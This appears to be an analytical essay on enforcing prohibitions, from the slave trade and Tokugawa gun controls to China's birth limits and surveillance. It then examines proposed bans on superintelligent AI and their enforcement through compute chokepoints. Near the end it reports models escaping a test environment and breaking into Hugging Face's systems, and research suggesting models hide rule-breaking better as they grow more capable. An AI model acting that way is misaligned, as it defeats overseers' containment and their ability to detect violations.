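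Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Just before the ban, British ships carried about half of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar with slave labour.

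About 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the slave trade, mostly sailors who caught diseases off West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign also cost an average of 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols made up only 0.05 percentage points of that. Most of the rest was lost business, because British merchants gave up the slave trade, British colonies sold less sugar, and consumers paid more for it. These losses depend on estimates of what Britain would have earned otherwise, but they suggest that Britain, with the world's strongest navy, spent far less on policing the ban than it lost by obeying it while competitors did not.

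For four decades the campaign achieved little. The United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had all agreed in principle by 1826 to end the trade, but none accepted terms that would have let British warships stop it effectively. Slavers changed flags, often to the American one. In the late 1840s more than 78,000 people a year were still leaving West Africa as slaves, almost as many as at the peak in the 1780s. Britain was partly to blame, because in 1846 it stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than its colonies' sugar, and growers in Brazil and Cuba bought more slaves to meet the new demand.

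Force worked better than treaties in suppressing the Atlantic slave trade. In 1839 the British Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil gave in that September and began to enforce its own ban. Cuba, the last large importer, followed in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade.

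But Britain coerced only countries that could not fight back. It backed down in 1841 and 1858, when the United States objected to searches of ships flying its flag, and in 1845 it suspended a search agreement that had angered the French. France freed its colonial slaves in 1848 because of a revolution at home, and the United States did not accept mutual searches until 1862, during its civil war.

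The slave trade was also easier to police than drug trafficking. It required ships and capital, and some treaties let courts condemn a vessel that was equipped to carry slaves even if none were aboard. Even so, about thirty warships could not watch the whole West African coast. By the late 1830s Cuba and Brazil were the only large buyers left, and the trade ended when the buyers' governments closed their ports to slave ships.

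Nadelmann attributed the power of such campaigns to a belief in common humanity that crosses borders. Kaufmann and Pape disagree in the case of Britain's campaign against slavery. Its core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Many feared that God would punish England for its sins, and they associated slavery with the aristocrats and bishops who restricted their own rights. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters and often held the balance between the main parties. Governments found it safer to continue the campaign than to offend them.

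Britain could coerce Brazil's government into ending the slave trade without convincing it that the trade was wrong, but for two generations enough British voters had to believe that it was. A powerful state might impose a technology ban on weaker states in the same way, if its own citizens were willing to give up the technology first. The British case gives little reason to expect that this would work against an equally powerful state.

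### The guns that Japan did not give up

Tokugawa Japan is the best-known example of a country that supposedly gave up a military technology. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese travellers brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. According to Perrin, Japan began to turn away from guns in 1603, when the Tokugawa family took power as shoguns (military rulers), and hardly used them for over two centuries after 1637. The government restricted manufacture, and the samurai resented a weapon that let a quickly trained peasant kill an expert swordsman. Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that, in Perrin's account, the Japanese had in effect abolished guns without ever officially outlawing them.

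Perrin concluded that people can control technology. In *A Giant Step Back*, the historian Richard Watt (1979) doubted that the example of a closed feudal country during a long peace was enough to support that conclusion.

Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up the gun. Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that an order of 1588 told peasants to hand in all their weapons, but the authorities were mainly concerned with swords, which marked a man as a warrior. Peasants went on using guns to hunt and to protect crops. In 1687 peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. After a major uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor promptly gave them back. One estimate is that the country had 150,000 to 200,000 guns during the Tokugawa period. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and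 regalia*, describes how guns became tools for some owners and ceremonial objects for others.

Shooting people became rare. An ordinance of 1610 set death as the penalty for everyone in a village whose members used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Villages also did much of the policing. They kept track of who held each gun, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because it considered him selfish. Lords and peasants had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, and peasants who took guns to a protest usually fired them only as signals. Enomoto argues that lords kept to this partly because they feared losing legitimacy among the villagers.

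Japan's government relied on voluntary compliance as well as coercion. It combined harsh collective punishment with a weapons licensing system that villagers helped to run, and it allowed the uses that most of them needed. People also had less reason to carry weapons once the authorities protected them from bandits and hostile neighbours.

The restrictions on gunsmiths come closer to a technology ban. The shogunate concentrated authorised production in a few towns and paid some gunsmiths a stipend even if they made no guns, so that they would not look for other customers. Production eventually fell, and gun design stagnated. Flintlocks, which were more advanced than the matchlocks in use, reached Japan in 1643 but never spread. Some lords evaded the controls and quietly built up arsenals, including those of the wealthy domain of Sendai, according to Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure,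 Transport and Tourism (MLIT).

Peace may explain the stagnation in Japanese firearms as well as the controls do, since nobody was fighting a war that better guns could win. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers saw that they could not resist foreign powers with outdated weapons and began to rearm. Such controls may last for centuries if no outside rival is improving the technology.

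### China's one-child policy

China's government tried to control how many children couples had, a much more private matter. In 1979 several provinces began to limit couples to one child, and the Communist Party announced the policy nationally in September 1980. Officials issued birth permits, checked women for pregnancy, and pressed them to have an intrauterine device fitted after one child and to be sterilised after two. Families with one child received benefits. Violators faced fines that could exceed a year's income, and state employees could lose their jobs. *Illegal births and legal abortions* notes that until 2001 most of the policy rested on party and administrative decisions, many of them provincial, rather than on laws.

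During the harshest campaign of China's one-child policy, in 1983, doctors performed about 14 million abortions and 21 million sterilisations. Many women had no real choice. Couples also aborted female fetuses so that their one permitted child would be a boy, and by 2004 about 121 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a normal ratio of about 105. Other parents hid their children from the authorities, which could leave the children without the registration they needed for school. Some couples lost their only child when they were too old to have another.

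Many rural families resisted China's one-child policy because they needed sons to work the land and support them in old age. From 1984 the government let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, and it set looser limits for most ethnic minorities. By the late 1990s the strict one-child rule applied to only about 35 percent of the population. The government had officials in every village and few legal limits on its power, but it still relaxed the rule where demand for more children was strongest.

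It is less clear how many births the policy prevented. *Socioeconomic determinants of rural women's desired fertility* puts the average at about six children per woman between 1950 and 1970. The average then fell from 5.8 in 1970 to about 2.7 in 1979 and about 1.6 in the 2000s, so about three-quarters of the fall came before the one-child policy could have had any effect. During the 1970s the government was already running a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China’s One-Child Policy*, argue that this campaign was coercive too. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Whyte wrote that compulsory limits lasted forty-five years and continued long after they had stopped lowering the birth rate.

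China's government claimed that its birth limits had prevented 400 million births. Its family planning commission got this figure by assuming that the birth rate would otherwise have kept declining as slowly as it did in 1950–70. Whyte and colleagues reject the claim. They compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and found that those countries' rates also fell substantially without a one-child policy. They add that China's faster economic growth would probably have lowered its birth rate even more quickly.

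Gietel-Basten and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, built a "synthetic China", a weighted mixture of other countries chosen to match China's record before birth limits. They concluded that the 1970s campaign greatly lowered births and that the one-child policy added little. The demographer Daniel Goodkind objected in a *Formal comment* that they never estimated the combined effect of all the birth limits, because they started a new comparison at 1979, when the earlier campaign had already lowered births. In a 2017 paper, Goodkind had calculated that without any limits since 1971, China would have had 360 to 520 million more people by 2015. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) disputed his data and methods.

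The disagreement is partly about whether to measure the effect of the one-child rule alone or of all forty-five years of birth limits. The rule may have added little to what the existing limits and economic growth would have achieved, even if the limits had a large effect overall. The evidence against a large additional effect is fairly good, because different comparisons lead to the same conclusion. Coercion may still have reduced births, since the 1970s campaign was also coercive and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of its pressure from those of its persuasion.

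Births in China rose to nearly 18 million in 2016, after the government allowed all couples two children, but fell to about 9 million by 2023. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* reports that neither looser limits nor measures such as "baby bonuses" have significantly raised fertility. Most couples apparently no longer wanted the children the state had forbidden. A government can easily mistake such a change in preferences for successful enforcement, and keep punishing people for decades after the reason for doing so has gone.

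### What digital surveillance adds

China's birth officials depended on village visits and informers. Governments can now use computers to watch far more people at much lower cost, which might let them enforce bans that once needed public cooperation. The political scientist Xu Xu tested part of this in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). He argued that dictators normally don't know who opposes them, so they use public services to try to keep everyone content. If surveillance identifies the most determined opponents, the government can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

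Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems. After installing them, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Better information seems to have let officials replace some voluntary support with force. The results also suggest that a government with good surveillance has less reason to earn legitimacy, which could leave it more exposed if the surveillance fails.

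*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studies contracts for facial recognition in China. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and areas that had bought more went on to have less unrest. To check that the technology was responsible, the researchers looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest in areas where the police had more facial recognition than in areas where they had less. The companies with government contracts also developed more new software, including products for private customers.

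Both studies concern political opposition, not secret research. Protesters have to gather in public, where cameras can identify them, but a scientist can break a ban in an ordinary laboratory while behaving exactly like colleagues who obey it.

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that surveillance in China still relies mainly on the Communist Party's organisation and a network of informants, perhaps 1 percent of the population, rather than on cameras. He thinks other governments would find these harder to copy than the technology. Officials can also misuse digital systems. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou changed the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 people to red, which stopped them from travelling. Most of those people had been trying to recover money from failing rural banks.

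Surveillance may be popular while people don't know how the government uses it. Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao surveyed 750 Chinese students about social credit systems, which reward or punish people and companies for their conduct. Students who read that the systems could be used for repression supported them less, while reading that the systems helped keep order did not raise support. So a ban that relies on surveillance may also need censorship to keep public support.

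False alarms are another problem when violators are rare. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning a catastrophic violation, roughly the share that Bostrom found plausible. A system that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand will produce about 7,900 correct alarms and 8 million false ones, so officers will investigate about a thousand people for every violator they find. If only 10,000 people have the necessary skills and ten of them are planning a violation, the same system will produce about ten correct alarms and ten false ones. Better technology therefore helps most when the number of people who could break the ban is already small.

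### Enforcers that need no persuading

Human enforcers can refuse orders or take bribes, which is why Hume thought every government rests on opinion. Advanced AI might remove this limit on coercion. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers institutions that have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. It concludes that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more if the world's main powers agreed to set it up and nothing from outside destroyed it.

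Their argument addresses the usual reasons institutions change. Leaders die, and their successors want different things, but software doesn't age. People also reinterpret written rules over time. An institution could instead store AI systems that understand what its founders meant, and consult them in new situations. It could keep copies in many places, compare them to detect errors, and restore any system whose goals had drifted. AI police and soldiers designed to be loyal would not demand pay, sympathise with protesters or plan a coup, so the institution would not need staff who believed in it.

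Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what would be possible without claiming that it would be desirable. The scheme depends on developers making AI that reliably does what its owners intend. If they made a subtle mistake, the institution might preserve it as reliably as the intended goals. People would still have to agree on those goals, build the first systems and hand over power to them. Legitimacy would matter most at that stage, and an engineer who secretly gave the systems a different loyalty could take over the institution. Once the systems held power, the ban could survive even if every living person came to oppose it.

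Coercion might completely replace voluntary compliance most clearly in a state where AI had replaced the whole staff. Automated enforcers could police a ban on engineered pathogens without breaking it. Using them to enforce a ban on superintelligence is more difficult, because AI able to replace a state's whole staff is close to what the ban is meant to prevent, and the ban may already cover it.

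Governments could enforce a ban on advanced AI using weaker AI, which can already search satellite images, financial records and messages for signs of a violation. But people would have to decide whom to arrest and carry out the arrests, so governments would still need willing staff. The weaker AI might also fail against violators who had secretly built stronger systems.

The other possibility is to exempt the enforcers from the ban. This might make sense if the main fear is that terrorists or reckless companies will misuse advanced AI, since one closely guarded system might protect everyone. But if the fear is that nobody can control such a system, the enforcers' own AI could cause the catastrophe. An exemption would also repeat the inequality of the nuclear treaty in a more extreme form, since the exempt institution might be able to dominate everyone else permanently. Other powers would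 have strong reasons to reject the exemption, and they would have to agree to it before any automated enforcer existed to compel them.

### Six conditions

Nadelmann's criteria and the history of bans suggest six conditions under which coercion can make up for a lack of willing compliance.

- **Few actors:** only a small number of people, firms or states are able to break the ban.
- **Visible activity:** outsiders can detect a violation without help from the violator.
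- **A chokepoint:** the activity needs an input that few suppliers make, so whoever controls that input controls the activity.
- **Loyal enforcers:** the people or states that carry out the coercion keep doing so when it becomes costly.
- **Tolerable leakage:** the ban achieves its purpose even if some violations continue.
- **Stable cost of violation:** breaking the ban does not become cheaper or more rewarding over time.

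The amount of leakage a ban can tolerate determines how well the other conditions have to be met. The drug-policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins (2025) observes that prohibitions often shrink a market, but they also create enforcement costs and criminal income, and the remaining market can become more harmful. These results may be acceptable for a drug, but not for a weapon that could kill millions the first time someone used it.

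The entries in the table are judgements based on the cases as the earlier sections and this one describe them.

| Ban | Few actors | Visible | Chokepoint | Loyal enforcers | Tolerable leakage | Stable cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic slave trade, from 1807 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Ended after 60 years |
| Gun violence in Tokugawa Japan | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rare for two centuries |
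| More than one child in China | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lasted 35 years; effect disputed |
| Alcohol in the United States | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Repealed after 13 years |
| Opium in Afghanistan, from 2022 | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Fell by 95 percent, then partly recovered |
| Acquiring nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Nine states have them |
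| Chemical weapons | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Declared stocks destroyed; some use continues |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | 99.5 percent phased out |
| Heritable gene editing | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | One known violator |

Coercion can fail even when the banned activity is easy to detect. Afghan poppy fields are visible by satellite, but farmers replanted them when opium prices rose and other work disappeared. A ban can still be enforced without meeting every condition. Britain had no control over the demand for slaves, but its navy kept up patrols for sixty years and eventually had only two large buyers left to stop.

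The bans on nuclear and biological weapons both apply to states and are meant to prevent enormous harm. The main difference is that a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is made in large, specialised plants, whereas a biological weapon can be made with the same equipment as a vaccine. Inspectors therefore had much more to count when checking compliance with the nuclear ban. If cheaper methods removed the need for large nuclear plants, members of the nuclear ban would have to rely much more on one another's willingness to comply, as members of the biological ban do.

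## How would the proposed bans on superintelligent AI be enforced?

No country has banned superintelligence, but campaigners, researchers and legislators have made several proposals for a ban. These range from a short public statement that does not specify how a ban would be enforced to a draft treaty that would allow governments to destroy data centres as a last resort.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would watch | Heaviest penalty |
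|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence, until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Nobody named | None |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, and the most advanced AI until new rules exist | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Superintelligence and automated AI research | The Home Secretary's inspectors, with reports from chip suppliers | Life in prison; fines of 10 percent of turnover |
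| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | International inspectors who track chips | Sanctions, then destruction of facilities |

### Promises without penalties

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the October 2025 statement. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and until the public strongly supports it. It doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. Requiring public support would give later generations a say in whether to keep the ban, which may help with the problem that they never agreed to it.

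According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. This suggests that the idea appeals to people in both main American parties, though a public figure risks little by signing a letter.

The White House accord of September 2026 is only "morally binding", so breaking it carries no legal penalty. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump had already signed an order in June setting up a voluntary process for developers to share their models with the government before release.

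Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objects to letting companies make commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. He told Roll Call that this "is not how this works in any other industry" (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, Senator Bernie Sanders's office complains that AI companies have said they would pause if their technology became hard to operate safely, but have done nothing meaningful to back this up. The companies may be insincere, but Levi's account of quasi-voluntary compliance suggests another explanation, that a company willing to stop may carry on because it expects its competitors to carry on.

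### The American bill

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a ban with a moratorium. The ban covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the definition quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the moratorium covers systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about twice that many in 2022, so the threshold is low by current standards. The moratorium would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

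People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, compares this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning the government could force them to dissolve. The department would also monitor advanced systems for dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

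Enforcement would depend on a department that doesn't exist yet, under a president who might not support the ban. A hostile president could weaken enforcement by appointing lax regulators, much as Congress weakened Prohibition by funding only a modest force to police it. A president who wanted the moratorium to continue could prolong it by never fully staffing the department.

### The British bill

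Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, wrote it. ControlAI's draft of the text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

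The draft makes it a crime to develop such a system intentionally or recklessly. Developers could not defend themselves by saying they meant to do good or had followed a voluntary safety code. Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would order its models, code and equipment destroyed.

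To catch violators early, the draft would regulate three kinds of "precursor".

- **Resources**, above all compute. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their AI chips, how much computing power each customer gets and, where they know it, what it is for. Any supplier that suspected a crime would have to report it.
- **Skills**, such as carrying out cyberattacks or manipulating people without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their systems at these.
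- **Accelerants**, meaning research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to reach. The draft names automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI, and would punish it as severely as building superintelligence.

Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems. They could forbid the company to watch the tests, which would make it harder to train a system to pass them. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law, but would have to give Parliament reasons for each renewal.

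Several provisions seem likely to make the ban more acceptable. The main prohibitions bind the government itself, which avoids the double standard that weakens the nuclear treaty. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament at least every six months why the required precautions were adequate and no stricter than necessary. People who reported violations would get anonymity and protection from retaliation, which could matter a great deal, since scientists who knew about He Jiankui's experiment did not speak out publicly.

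Inspectors could not enter private homes. This would spare ordinary people the kind of intrusion that Germans in Schmelz's surveys disliked most, but inspectors could miss dangerous AI if it ever became cheap enough to train at home.

### Catching a project before it succeeds

It might be impossible to punish a developer who succeeded in building superintelligence, because a system that met the British definition could defeat the police and soldiers who would have to enforce the sentence. The threat of punishment therefore has to deter developers before they succeed, which is a good reason for both bills to forbid earlier steps.

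The deterrence formula shows how much the type of penalty matters. Suppose a company with a turnover of £50 billion values a secret project at £100 billion. The British fine would be at most £5 billion, and a court would also destroy the system. If the company cared only about money, these penalties would deter it only if its chance of being caught was at least 95 percent. If the company was worth £500 billion and a court would instead dissolve it, as under the American bill, a 17 percent chance would be enough.

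Prison may deter directors more than fines do, because they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. But people who believe a rival is about to build superintelligence first may think they have little to lose, and those who believe their own system would save the world may not be deterred at all.

### Why chips are a chokepoint

Enforcers could monitor the hardware used for AI, though not everyone who understands the technology. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. The largest data centres play roughly the same role for superintelligence as enrichment plants do for nuclear weapons. They hold tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, use as much electricity as a city, and are visible to satellites.

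Several proposals use this chokepoint. The American bill would use export controls as part of a policy to prevent superintelligence abroad. A separate Sanders bill, published in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would let a British minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea of a kill switch, and argues that such a power works only if other countries agree when and how to use it.

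Counting chips would not be enough, however. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, about 2,900 of them would need 100 days to reach the American threshold of 10^25 operations. A data centre with 100,000 of them could do it in three days, and newer chips are faster. A company could train an illegal system in a few days and run a lawful service for the rest of the year. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, but the British register would record their purpose only "so far as is known to the provider".

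### What weakens the chokepoint

Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given ability. If they cut it to a third each year, which is the low end of estimates for language models, a system that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take 10^24 in about two years. A fixed compute threshold would then no longer cover systems as capable as those it once banned, so legislators would have to keep lowering it.

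AI may also be speeding up the search for better methods. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. This helps explain why both bills include a rule against using AI to automate AI research. But that rule is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher who lets an AI choose the next experiment looks much like one who chooses it personally and has an AI write the code.

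Another weakness is that some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. In late 2026 the best of these open-weight models were only months behind the best models overall. Nobody can recall published weights, and improving an existing model usually takes far less compute than training a new one. A ban that began today would therefore come after capable AI had already spread around the world. It could still stop much larger training runs, and if more capable AI requires them, the chokepoint would remain effective for longer.

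Smuggling chips is also easier than hiding an enrichment plant. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China in the previous year despite American export controls. Even the lower figure is over three times the number of H100s needed to reach the American threshold in 100 days. But the controls targeted one country and the chips were legal almost everywhere else, so smuggling might be harder if every major power had to account for its chips.

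### The treaty draft

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team tried to address these weaknesses in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips in one place would have to register it and accept monitoring.

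Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. A violator could stay below the registration limit, but only by training very slowly or by linking many small sites. More efficient training methods would shorten the time, so the draft also restricts research into them, along with research that helps people avoid detection. This restriction comes closest to what Barnett feared, because it means policing research and publication as well as chips.

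States that refused to cooperate would face sanctions and, as a last resort, the destruction of their facilities. Destroying a data centre might stop a training run, but not if someone had already copied the model elsewhere. Similarly, the strikes on Iran wrecked enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to find the uranium. The threat of force would also be credible only against some states. Bombing data centres in China or the United States, the two most important countries to restrain, would risk nuclear war.

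The draft therefore works only if the two strongest AI powers join willingly. They could then coerce others. Its drafters think it would prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

### What polls say about a ban

Polls show broad support for restricting superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults with its statement in October 2025. In the survey, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Because of the wording, this figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who might accept the technology after enough testing. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation.

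In Britain, a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025 found that 60 percent supported outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans". Both polls came from organisations that campaign for a ban, which may have influenced the questions. Most people had probably thought little about the subject, so opinions could change quickly once a real law began to affect them.

People may support a ban without being willing to accept the losses it would cause. Gallup came closer to measuring that willingness in spring 2025, when it asked Americans to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. But slower progress is a mild and distant sacrifice. The question did not cover losing an AI service that people already use, a fall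 in the value of their pensions, or a confrontation with China. Support might fade once a ban applied to people's laptops, as Scott Alexander expected.

People may also support restrictions on AI for reasons largely unrelated to superintelligence. A 2026 poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* found that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. These people might support a halt to new data centres but stop supporting it if the centres ran on clean power.

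### Support inside AI companies

Some of the people best able to break a ban, who work at a few companies, support a ban themselves. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly endorsed the American bill. Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, thought the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a similar warning.

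These individuals chose to speak, so their statements don't show how common such views are among their colleagues. Fear of AI also doesn't always lead people to support a ban. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Some people who hold such views stay at AI companies because they think a careful developer is better than a careless one. Even so, a minority that believes in a ban could make it much easier to enforce, because a large secret project needs many skilled staff and any one of them could report it.

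The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti argues that slowing down would not address the danger of extinction, and that only a worldwide prohibition would. A slower pace might at least give governments more time to build the inspectorate that a ban would need.

### Governments that would have to enforce it

None of the three governments discussed here has endorsed a ban. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He was using the word as a new name for AI in general, so he may not have been rejecting a ban on superintelligence in the narrower sense. But he also described AI as a race that America was winning. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Vice-President J.D. Vance has sounded more cautious than Trump. According to Miotti, he told AI companies,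 "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

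China's position is less clear. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which suggests an interest in international rules, though not necessarily strict ones. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman criticising "fearmongering" about AI, and reports that President Xi Jinping believes AI will always remain under human control. Neither remark expresses support for a ban, and a government that expects to keep control of AI has less reason to want one.

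This lack of official support makes a ban hard to enforce, because governments control the export licences, inspectors and police it would need. Public opinion might eventually change governments' positions, but for now nobody is willing to impose the heaviest penalties that have been proposed.

### Would the bans cover AI that already exists?

Critics argue that the American bill would outlaw current AI as well as superintelligence. It would forbid developing, possessing, funding or deploying superintelligence or any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. Reason points out that one of these traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Another is the ability to hack into computers. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models could already automate research and hack into computers. Penalties would apply to reckless violations as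 well as intentional ones.

Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems. This is a better defense of the moratorium, which has a numerical threshold, than of the list of traits, which has none. If the critics read the text correctly, people who had downloaded a capable open-weight model might also be breaking the law by possessing it. Many otherwise law-abiding people would then be offenders, which would make them less likely to report others.

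The sponsors have already narrowed the definition of superintelligence once. Their summary of early September covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a "broad range" of tasks, while the bill they introduced later that month covers only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. They could narrow the list of traits too. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

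The British definition of superintelligence is narrower, but the draft's list of precursor skills is also broad. It includes an AI's ability to obtain money independently and use it to buy services or hire people. A developer whose software became better at running an online shop might have to show that it had taken the required precautions. The draft requires the burden to be proportionate to the risk, but lets ministers decide what that means.

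Supporters of a ban can answer that some vagueness is unavoidable because nobody has built superintelligence and a precise definition would be easy to evade. They also have a reason to draw the line early. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also cites research by Britain's AI Security Institute suggesting that models may get better at hiding rule-breaking as they become more capable. If so, inspectors who waited for clear proof of superintelligence might get it too late.

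But a vague law weakens deterrence if people suspect that complying won't protect them from punishment, as Iran's leaders might. A workable compromise might be to publish clear, measurable limits that regulators could update often. The British draft partly does this by letting ministers set test methods and thresholds.

### Lost benefits and rivals who do not sign

A ban could also block large benefits. AI far more capable than people might cure diseases or make everyone much richer, and during each year of delay people would die whom it could have saved. Trump told the UN that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Miotti replies that a ban on superintelligence would still allow the AI that science, defence and the economy need. The loss depends on whether narrower systems can provide most of the benefits, and on how early the ban takes effect. The American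 moratorium would stop large general-purpose models that might help medical researchers, even if those models were nowhere near superintelligence.

The most common objection in Washington is that China would carry on while the United States stopped. Some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev even though they were enemies. This precedent shows that rivals can agree, but Reagan did not disarm first, and the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases. An AI agreement would need similar checks on data centres and a way to find secret research.

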